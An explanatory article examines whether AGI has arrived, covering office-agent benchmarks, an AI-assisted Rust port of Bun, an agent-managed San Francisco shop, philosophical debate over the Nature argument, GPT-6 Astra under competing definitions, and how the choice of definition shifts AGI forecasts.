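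A program then checks whether the right data ended up in the right places in the simulated applications. The public version has 600 tasks, 100 each in finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support. *AssetForge* (2026) reports that the official score counts only complete successes on the first attempt, so an agent that updates nine of ten records correctly gets no credit for that task. This is harsh if a clerk could fix the last record in a minute, but fair if the agent is supposed to work overnight unsupervised.

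In April 2026, the best models scored below 10%, which shows that models already good at long programming tasks could still fail at office routines. Several generations of models have appeared since, so the score is now useful mainly as a baseline for measuring progress.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) covers a wider range of professions. More than 250 industry experts helped develop over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields, chosen with the help of the US government's classification of occupations. The benchmark leaves out physical work. In June 2026, agents fully passed an average of fewer than 1% of the tasks in the hardest tier. That average covers several combinations of model and harness, so the best may have done better, and it excludes the easier tiers. The benchmark's developers keep adding tasks, so a new score is comparable with June's only if both come from the same set.

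*Agents' Last Exam* argues that AI has had less economic effect than its test scores suggest, largely because most benchmarks do not measure sustained, valuable work. Benchmarks that did would give employers a better idea of what to expect, but they would not remove other obstacles to using AI, such as confidential files that an agent is not allowed to open or a customer who insists on speaking to a person.

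### Agents at work in software

Some agents have now done very large pieces of real work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude ported about 535,000 lines of Zig code in 11 days.

Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, estimated that a small team would have needed a full year for the rewrite. Such projects often take longer than planned. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that other developers keep adding features to the old program during the rewrite, and the team has to add them to the new one too. A nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years. A port that takes 11 days largely avoids this problem, so a kind of project that companies used to avoid becomes practical.

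An engineer working ten hours a day would have to read about 80 lines a minute to see every line once at a pace of almost 49,000 lines a day. Nobody can review code carefully at that speed, so supervision has to rely on automated checks and on reading selected parts. A port suits automated checks because the old program shows how the new one should behave, as in the MirrorCode benchmark.

Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the port. Few companies have an engineer who knows the program so well or has early access to the model. The Bun project is strong evidence that an agent can do a huge, well-defined task under expert supervision, but much weaker evidence that an agent can do the job of the engineer who decided to rewrite Bun and knew what could go wrong.

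Google DeepMind's figures cover the everyday work of a whole organisation. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Both can be true because an agent can write every line of a change after an engineer has told it what to build and rejected its first attempt.

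The 88% does not measure how much human effort remains, because a one-sentence hint and a day of joint work would both count as steering. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has automated some parts of AI research and development without significantly speeding up the whole process. This can happen when coding is only one stage of a project. If coding takes 40% of the time and AI cuts that to nothing, the project still takes 60% as long as before.

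### Hiring an agent to manage a shop

Sequoia's test is whether you can hire an agent, and it is easiest to apply to a job that an agent already has. In April 2026, the start-up Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco selling games, books and household goods, with an AI agent called Luna as its manager. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes a blog post in which Andon Labs says it left Luna to "do whatever it wanted" with the space.

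The first two columns below list a shop manager's duties and what reporters found. The other two list questions to ask about any such job and their likely answers.

| Duty | Who did it at Andon Market | Who would notice a mistake? | Cost if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and ordering stock | Luna, with some large, needless orders | Staff unpacking the boxes | Money tied up in goods that don't sell |
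| Setting prices | Luna | Customers, if prices are too high; perhaps nobody, if they are too low | A small loss on every sale |
| Hiring staff | Luna, from job advert to interview | Colleagues, after some weeks | Months of poor work, or a claim of unfair treatment |
| Planning shifts | Luna, with errors | Staff, usually the same day | A closed shop or an unpaid worker |
| Greeting customers and filling shelves | People | Customers | Lost sales |
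| Signing the lease | Andon Labs | The landlord | Years of rent |

Luna did most of the managing, which took more than one skill. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) adds that it also dealt with suppliers. Several of its mistakes were easy to notice, such as the surplus of candles reported in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). But bad pricing or unfair hiring could go unnoticed for much longer, so a lack of reports about them is not strong evidence that Luna priced and hired well.

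An owner can estimate the yearly cost of undetected mistakes in each duty:

cost = N × e × (1 − d) × c

An agent's uncaught mistakes cost N × e × (1 − d) × c a year, where N is the number of decisions, e the share that are wrong, d the share of wrong ones that someone catches in time, and c the cost of each one that nobody catches. Suppose an agent places 200 orders a year, 3% are wrong, staff catch two-thirds of those in time, and each of the rest costs $400. The yearly cost is 200 × 0.03 × 1/3 × 400, or $800. If the agent also hires ten people, one hire in ten is a mistake, 80% of those mistakes aren't caught in time, and each of those costs $10,000, the hiring mistakes cost 10 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 10,000, or $8,000. This owner should use any spare time to check the hires before the orders. To decide whether to employ the agent at all, the owner should make the same estimate for a human manager,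 who will also make mistakes.

The shop has not yet shown that an agent can do the job well for long, and the local reports date from its first weeks. Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU that was unlikely. Even early sales would be hard to interpret, because people visit Andon Market out of curiosity about its manager, and it has had publicity from Axios and Bloomberg that an ordinary shop could not count on.

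Andon Labs has since used the same arrangement in cafés. Fortune (2026) reports that a lead agent makes the decisions, other agents handle purchasing, messages and logistics, and people do the physical work. The company's co-founder Lukas Petersson says the cafés have no human "decision-makers". Apart from the physical work, this is a more direct test of whether agents can fill a job than any of the benchmarks, but a handful of shops and cafés is too few to give a reliable success rate.

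### Changes in employment

Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA studied hiring on the website Upwork, following 49,610 freelancers from January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT's release, to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, job history and client ratings also became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would get hired, while their hourly rate became more useful. Clients still hired people, but demand shifted towards cheaper freelancers.

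Some of the lost work may have gone to agents, but clients could also have used chatbots to write things like product descriptions themselves. Neither would show that AI can fill a freelancer's job, which includes finding clients and agreeing with them on what they want. The data also end before Fable 5 and Astra, so they cannot show the effect of the models behind the latest claims that AGI has arrived.

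Demand has grown elsewhere. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, written with Upwork, reported that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. OpenAI benefits if people believe its products create work as well as replace it, but this kind of shift is common when a tool makes part of a service cheaper.

Suppose AI halves the hours a translator needs for each document. If lower prices lead clients to order 50% more translations, total hours fall by a quarter. If clients order three times as many, total hours rise by half. The AI is equally capable in both cases, so employment figures alone are not enough to determine whether it meets a definition of AGI based on ability.

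## How researchers argue over whether the threshold has been crossed

Employment figures depend on prices and demand as well as ability, so some researchers have argued directly from what AI systems can do. The best-known argument that AGI has arrived, "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?", appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before GPT-6 Astra. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen wrote it with Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include machine learning, linguistics and data science. They answered yes, writing that "the evidence is clear".

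### The argument in *Nature*

Johnson summarises the argument for the University of California, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on a philosophy news site, quotes the main passages. The steps are roughly these:

1. A system has general intelligence if its mental abilities are broad enough and deep enough. Breadth covers areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means performing well in them.
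2. Clear cases set the standard for "enough". Individual people have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator does not.
3. People make mistakes, nobody masters every subject, and very few make revolutionary discoveries. General intelligence therefore can't require any of these things.
4. People judge one another's intelligence from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head. The same should apply to machines.
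5. Current language models hold conversations, reach gold-medal standard in academic olympiads and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields. We credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.
6. So current language models have general intelligence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Kenny Easwaran questions the assumption that people have general intelligence. Turing had a precise idea of a universal computer, but Easwaran doubts that Turing would have applied it to intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply to the comment, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, and so answers the comment's title question yes in one sense and no in another. Chen's group could accept this and compare people and machines one ability at a time, as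 Hendrycks and colleagues do, but the result would be a profile of abilities with gaps.

Step 5 relies heavily on examinations. The evidence on practical reasoning was much weaker, since the best agent in October 2025 had matched professionals on only one in 40 freelance projects. Chen's group could fairly answer that no single person would do well on all those projects either, because few people are skilled in both architecture and animation.

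A reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a thread on another philosophy blog, thinks the comparison with humans is too generous to LLMs. In the reader's view, we should expect more of LLMs because they have far more data, memory and energy than any person. The reader compares the argument to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and claiming to have achieved flight because the projectile moves like a bird. This objection is a good reason to state the resources behind a result, as Majumdar's definition already requires, but it does not show that the system can't do the task.

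### Bodies, goals and consciousness

Chen's group rejects the objection that intelligence needs a body. It argues that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, finds the group inconsistent because it accuses critics of bias towards humans when they mention tasks that involve controlling a body, yet its own informal definition of AGI uses humans as the standard: a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. The simplest fix is to limit the claim to tasks that a person can do through a computer.

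The comment also accepts that language models do not form independent goals and that even coding agents typically wait for a user to start them. But it argues that an Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers would be intelligent even if it never acted unprompted. Will Conner objects that general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting while pursuing them, which the oracle does not do.

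Agents already do some of this. An agent asked to repair a checkout program sets itself the smaller goal of reading the refund code, though it did not choose the repair. But the oracle example is a problem for anyone who uses the *Nature* comment to support a claim about agents. An oracle that only answers questions cannot manage a shop or finish a software project, so even if the comment's argument is sound, it does not show that an agent can complete a long task.

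Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, quotes a passage in which Chen's group calls intelligence "a functional property that can be realized in different substrates". By that definition, a system can qualify as intelligent whether or not it is conscious. Asking a model would not settle whether it is conscious because, as a commenter at Leiter Reports points out, developers have trained models to say they are not.

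### Generality without expertise

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had arrived because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. By their standard, a system needs a wide range of abilities but very little skill in each.

In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. He reasons that a language model trains on one task, as a chess program does, but predicting text draws on knowledge of subjects such as medicine and cooking, which a program can't learn from chess.

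Human brains seem to separate language from reasoning. People with brain damage can lose the ability to use words and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation, and that they can use other programs for tasks they do poorly. This explains why a user can ask a model for almost anything. It doesn't explain how often the answer will be good, which someone who wants an agent to prepare tax returns needs to know.

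*AGI is Here*, a February 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, sets a slightly higher standard. Its author had used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 for about two weeks, and judged them by four criteria. An AGI should be able to:

- think, including reasoning in new ways;
- plan, including actions nobody has imagined before;
- achieve goals, including intermediate goals it sets itself;
- "meaningfully attempt" most tasks a human can do.

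The author thinks the models clearly meet the first three. The fourth is debatable because they can't make a peanut butter sandwich, which the author attributes to their harnesses. The post calls the result "minimum viable AGI", a system just general enough to deserve the label. Such a system does not need a robot body or a full solution to continual learning.

Commenters pointed out that the post gives no examples of the models meeting the criteria. One wrote that the models are much less competent outside coding. Another argued that a model that has no continual learning and is limited to tasks that take a person about 12 hours could not replace even a junior remote worker. The same commenter suspected that the two limits are connected, because long tasks may fail when the context window runs out. Someone else replied that agents may already have a weak form of continual learning when they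 update their notes and work in groups.

The word "attempt" makes the fourth criterion easy to meet. A model that tries 100 kinds of office work and fails at 70 has still attempted all of them. The author told commenters that the post was not meant as a rigorous argument, and hoped it would push people to act on the risks of AI. One reader worried that announcing AGI too early would underwhelm people and make them ignore later warnings.

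### What good behaviour can prove

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects step 4 of the *Nature* argument, which infers intelligence from behaviour. In a comment at Daily Nous, he imagines a machine with a table that lists a suitable reply to everything a person could type. The machine would pass any typed test by looking up the answers, but nobody would call it intelligent.

Nobody could build this lookup table, because a keyboard with 50 characters can produce 50²⁰⁰, or about 10³⁴⁰, different messages of 200 characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real system that answers new questions well must therefore be doing something other than looking up the answers. Maudlin replies that the size of the table is irrelevant, because the example shows that good answers do not guarantee intelligence. We should also consider how engineers made the system, just as a shopper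 who can usually recognise fruit at a glance should look more closely after learning that many people are making convincing fakes.

Feser goes further and argues that computers can only simulate intelligence. Feser compares them to a stage magician, whose tricks never become real magic, however good they get, because they rely on ordinary methods. In Feser's view, computers process symbols by their form rather than their meaning, as Searle does in the Chinese room thought experiment, so better programs only produce better simulations. One reader replied that a computer able to do any human job would have enormous consequences whether or not its intelligence was genuine. Another asked which behaviour Feser thinks a computer could never produce. Unless Feser names one, no test result can count for or against the argument, and a functional claim about AGI can be true even if Feser is right.

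Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that models can give the same answers as people while judging the evidence differently. They describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, and their final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while models tended to give confident ratings.

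Chen's group responds to errors like these by pointing out that people also have false memories and state them confidently. That does not fully answer this experiment, because people handled the uncertainty better than the models under the same conditions. The difference matters for an agent working alone, which has to recognise a doubtful case before it can ask for help. But the experiment dates from 2025, so someone would have to repeat it to find out whether Astra has the same fault.

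*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly argues that higher benchmark scores are not evidence of general intelligence, because the available benchmarks do not cover everything it requires. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors add economic evidence, including an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That forecast covers the whole economy and depends on how widely companies use AI as well as on what AI can do.

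*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) takes the most extreme position, arguing that AGI is impossible because building it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. The history of language models is a reason to doubt this argument. Bergen, one of the four researchers behind the *Nature* comment, told Johnson that researchers had built very capable systems without understanding why they worked. If training can produce an ability that its developers cannot explain, they may not need an adequate model of human thought to build a machine that matches it.

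### Marcus, Bach and Goertzel on what is missing

When Jensen Huang wrote in September that AGI had arrived, Gary Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester. Marcus's criticism of the announcement is correct, but it doesn't show that Huang's claim is false. Other people can supply a definition and test the claim against it, as Forrester tried to do.

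Three days earlier, Marcus (2026) had assessed Astra itself in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He called it impressive and welcomed its use of explicit symbols to describe unfamiliar games, an approach he had recommended for nearly a decade. He thought the main question was how robust this ability is. He expected Astra to do best on tasks with checkable answers and to have many problems with open-ended work. The weak results on freelance projects and other work without automatic checks give this prediction some support, though most of them come from earlier models.

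Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such failure would disprove a claim that Astra matches people at everything, but not a claim that it matches them at most tasks. A brilliant adult may also be unable to do something that an eight-year-old finds easy, such as speaking the child's language.

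In the same article, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney says she does not believe Astra is AGI, because no definition or measure is stable enough to support that judgement. Her reason supports withholding a verdict, since without a way to measure AGI nobody can show that Astra lacks it either.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to learn from the whole internet or use vast computing power for the simplest query, as current systems do. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better.

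The *Nature* comment replies that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who needed a single year. This reply works if AGI means present skill, but not if the definition includes learning new tasks, because someone who needs ten years for every new game will never become good at most of them. Astra's original training used enormous amounts of data, but it then learned ARC Prize's unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do. Bach's objection therefore applies more clearly to how developers make these systems than to how quickly the finished systems learn a new game.

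Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Taken literally, the first claim is close to a concession. A system that could do everything Goertzel can do at a computer would meet several definitions of AGI. The complaint about creativity is harder to judge because there is no agreed test for it. Chen's group would answer that most people never produce revolutionary ideas, yet we still consider them generally intelligent.

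Goertzel's side has a stronger argument about lasting learning. His 2007 definition with Pennachin requires an AGI to learn to solve problems that were unknown when it was created, and Forrester found that Astra loses what it learns in a run when the run ends. The best reply is that saved notes can carry learning into later runs, though they suit facts and rules better than practised skills.

### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

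On 10 September 2026, AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed for AGI over several decades. Some are older than language models, such as the Lovelace Test, which a system passes by creating something its designers cannot explain through its design. For this test and Turing's game, AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. AGI Society found results for Astra on several proposed components of general intelligence, but nobody had directly evaluated Astra on others.

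The verdicts below apply the main definitions to the public evidence from that month.

| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth alone (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Met | Models from 2023 already qualified |
| *Nature* comment | Met | Its authors had accepted weaker models |
| "Figure things out" (Sequoia) | Met | Astra worked out new games, and the definition sets no minimum |
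| Levels of AGI, Competent | Not tested | Requires comparison with skilled adults on most cognitive tasks |
| Most paid work (OpenAI's charter) | Not met | Completed 41.4% of AutomationBench's clerical tasks |
| Ten mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not met | Lost what it learned between runs |
| Learning efficiency (ARC Prize) | Met for the games, not tested beyond them | Matched people with OpenAI's harness |
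| Planning and self-revision (Chojecki) | Not tested | Requires scores on all ten scales |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Not met | Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of the ten |

The verdict on paid work holds only if office staff would complete more than 41.4% of the same clerical tasks. That seems likely, since the tasks come from ordinary business routines, but a human score would be better evidence. The verdict on the ten mental abilities is more secure, because Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks and one clear gap is enough to fail.

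Astra's release changed few of these verdicts. The three definitions it clearly meets were loose enough that earlier models met them too. The main change was in learning efficiency, where the best systems had been far below people a few months earlier. Someone who thinks AGI arrived in September 2026 rather than 2023 needs a definition that gives learning efficiency a lot of weight.

Later models strengthen the result for learning efficiency, since Claude Fable 5.2 plays the same games well with less help from its developer's memory features. To change the verdict on the ten mental abilities, an evaluator would have to show that a model can still apply in a new session what it learned in an earlier one.

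### The Marcus–Brundage bet

The ten tasks come from a bet between Marcus, who is sceptical of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They published the terms on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* They agree that completing eight of the ten would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

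| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level discoveries; convert published proofs into a form a computer can check |

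Under the bet's terms, developers may adapt an AI system to each task at a modest cost, perhaps $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but they may not use ten completely separate systems. A panel of judges will decide.

A system that did everything in the first two rows would complete only six tasks. To reach eight, it would also have to do two things that almost no one can do. This supports Forrester's claim that several of the tasks resemble superintelligence. Passing would be strong evidence of AGI, but failing would be weak evidence against it, because most generally intelligent people would fail too.

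Astra has come close to parts of the list. Its results on ARC Prize's 55 hidden games are relevant to the video-game task, but those games are small, and the task covers "almost any new video game". The Bun port produced far more than 10,000 lines of code, but Claude had a working program to copy and an expert supervising its work. The bet requires a system that can work from a plain description or with a non-expert user.

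### Can brilliant mathematics make up for gaps elsewhere?

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. AGI Society reports that an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proposed proof, and that OpenAI then used Astra to put it into a form a computer could check. In November, mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers.

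The proof of the Riemann hypothesis undermines one of the arguments that Quattrociocchi and his co-authors made. They argued that AI solutions to some of the questions the mathematician Paul Erdős left mostly reused known techniques, on problems that were sometimes just obscure. That was reasonable at the time. A paper that a reader quoted at Leiter Reports said the right expert could easily have solved the Erdős problems it covered. Nobody can say this about the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had tried to prove for more than a century and a half. Even if the proof combined known ideas, none of those experts had been able to find the right combination.

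Most definitions of AGI would give little extra credit for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. GPT-5 already had all ten available points for mathematics in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, so the proof would not have raised its total. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and mathematics is a tiny part of paid work. In the Marcus–Brundage bet, the proof could at most count as a Nobel-level discovery, which is one task of ten, and only if people played little or no part. The *Nature* comment requires breadth as well as depth for general intelligence, but does not require revolutionary discoveries.

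Exceptional mathematical ability could still lead to breadth indirectly. A system that was equally good at AI research might design a successor with better memory. But the original system's memory would be no better, and someone would still have to build the successor. Mathematics also suits AI better than most work does because a computer can check each step of a formal proof. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a system can judge a job applicant or settle a dispute between colleagues.

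The Navier–Stokes announcement also shows why anyone who claims the threshold has been crossed has to say which system crossed it. A company might have one model that finds proofs, another that controls robots and a third that keeps good notes. Together they might have a long list of abilities, but it would be wrong to credit Astra with all of them. If the company combined the models in one product, an evaluator could test that product as a single system.

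### Has anyone moved the goalposts?

People who believe AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by raising the standard each time AI meets it. To prove this, they need to show that the same person changed a criterion after seeing the result, because two people with different definitions are only disagreeing.

Forrester accuses Marcus of shifting the debate to the ten tasks after he helped to develop the definition with ten mental abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. But Marcus published the tasks in December 2024, before the paper appeared in October 2025. His use of more than one standard does make his position harder to determine, but Astra had met neither the definition nor the tasks. The charge would be fair only if a system had passed one and he had then insisted on the other.

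Marcus and Brundage changed two of their tasks after agreeing on them. They made the biography and obituary task harder by specifying that the results should match those in the *New York Times*. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they limited the mathematics task to proofs that rely on results already in, or within reach of, existing computer libraries, which makes it easier. The published terms include both changes, so the judges can take them into account.

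Quattrociocchi and his co-authors make the opposite accusation, that people have weakened the meaning of AGI until current systems fit. They object in particular to economic definitions, and say the original idea stressed flexibility and learning in new situations. Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book did stress these, but Gubrud's 1997 paper had already defined AGI partly by whether it could replace human intelligence in industrial and military operations, so the term has never had one fixed meaning for Chen's group to weaken.

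A better example is Huang, whose September claim rested on Astra's release and left out the billion-dollar company he had discussed in March. *AGI is Here* is harder to judge. It says its four criteria are probably what its author would have given in 2018, but nobody can check this because the author wrote them down only after using the models. Forrester avoided this problem by publishing its criteria before Astra's release.

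Musser notes that the AI field as a whole has also changed its standards, redrawing the boundary between people and machines after programs won at chess and Go. This was partly reasonable, since those programs showed that a machine could master a difficult game yet be unable to do anything else.

Some of the dispute would remain even if nobody changed their criteria. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares nearing AGI to driving into a region with vague borders. The passengers can agree on how far they have driven and still disagree about whether they have entered the region.

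A commenter on *AGI is Here* passes on a similar comparison from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which friends hike up a mountain into cloud. The mist thickens gradually, so they may never agree on when they entered the cloud, but they still have to tie themselves together before someone gets lost. They could agree at the bottom to tie up as soon as the person in front can no longer see the person at the back.

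## How the definition changes the forecast

Anyone who predicts when AGI will arrive has to choose a definition, and that choice can change the predicted year by decades even if the forecaster's expectations of what machines will do stay the same.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecasts gave the same chance that by 2116 machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which the survey called "full automation of labor".

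Surveys in 2016 and 2022 also found a gap of more than sixty years between forecasts for when machines could do every task and when they could do every job. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 352 researchers in the 2016 survey put full automation 122 years away. The two events should be nearly the same, because a job consists of tasks, and a machine that can do everything a surgeon does can presumably do a surgeon's job. Both questions also told people to consider only whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone would use them.

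Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them notice more obstacles. The word "occupation" may also have suggested physical work more strongly than "task" did. Or some people may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them to ignore adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, makes a similar mistake when it describes the 2116 estimate as requiring economic deployment.

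Forecasts of the same event also varied with how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues asked half the researchers how likely the event was by given years, and asked the other half for the years in which it would reach given probabilities. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers put the 50% point 34 years away, while the second group's put it 17 years away. The published date of 2047 combines these two results, which correspond to about 2057 and 2040.

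The forecast is also old. The same survey estimated that AI would take 27 years, until around 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. An AI-assisted proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, came after three years. The researchers were evidently far too cautious about mathematics, but this is weaker evidence that they were too cautious about physical work, such as wiring a new house, which they put 17 years away.

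### What newer forecasts predict

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the answers the panel gave in April and May. The survey defines AGI as a system on general sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It is compared with how professionals performed in 2025, so any later improvement they make by using AI does not raise the standard.

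The panel forecast when more than half its members would agree that such a system existed, not when one would first exist. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of this agreement happening before 2100. If it does, the median dates are 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The forecast is later without the condition that it happens at all. An 80% chance that it ever happens, multiplied by a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it ever does, gives a 40% chance by 2050. Experts gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same condition, which makes 60% overall. The unconditional chance therefore reaches 50% around 2057. This date is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers.

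The panel's AGI is in some ways easier to build than the 2023 survey's machines, which had to do physical work and cost less than people. Even so, the experts' date is three years later than the survey's. Different people answered, and a panel needs time to notice a new system and agree about it, so the later date does not show that experts have grown more cautious.

Several forecasts from November 2026 give much earlier dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He does not think AI has reached that point yet, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he calls it "totally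 wrong" to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work. Someone can therefore expect superintelligence soon and still reject the claim that AGI is here.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. Patel cites the same METR study, so his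 agreement adds less support than an independent forecast would.

AI researcher Ege Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). But Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

| Forecast | Event | Date or probability |
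|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
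| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, in Patel | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Suppose two people accept all of Erdil's predictions. The first calls a system AGI once it can master almost any unfamiliar game, and so expects AGI in 2027. The second waits until machines can do all human work, and so expects it in 2040. Their dates differ by 13 years even though they agree about every system that people will build in between.

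Other disagreements are about the systems themselves. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself so quickly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, puts the chance above 50%. A better definition would not narrow that gap. Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude that definitions explain only part of the disagreement about dates, because people in the same organisation with the same data often reach very different conclusions.

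### Sequoia's extrapolation

Grady and Sonya Huang's essay for Sequoia Capital gives dates for future capabilities without calling any of them "AGI". In January 2026, they estimated that agents could work reliably for 30 minutes and combined that figure with METR's seven-month doubling time. They projected that agents would reliably handle a day of expert work by 2028, a year's work by 2034 and a century's by 2037.

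Anyone can check this with one formula:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target length / starting length)

An eight-hour day is 16 times as long as 30 minutes, which takes four doublings, or 28 months. A working year of 2,000 hours is 4,000 times as long as 30 minutes, which takes almost 12 doublings. The last column uses the faster doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues estimated for METR in November 2026.

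| Target | Doublings | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-hour day | 4 | 28 months (May 2028) | 14 months (March 2027) |
| 2,000-hour year | 12.0 | 84 months (January 2033) | 43 months (August 2029) |
| 200,000-hour century | 18.6 | 130 months (November 2036) | 67 months (August 2031) |

The dates in the seven-month column roughly match the essay's, though the date for a year's work is somewhat earlier. The choice of trend shifts the date for a full day's work by 14 months and the date for a full century's work by more than five years.

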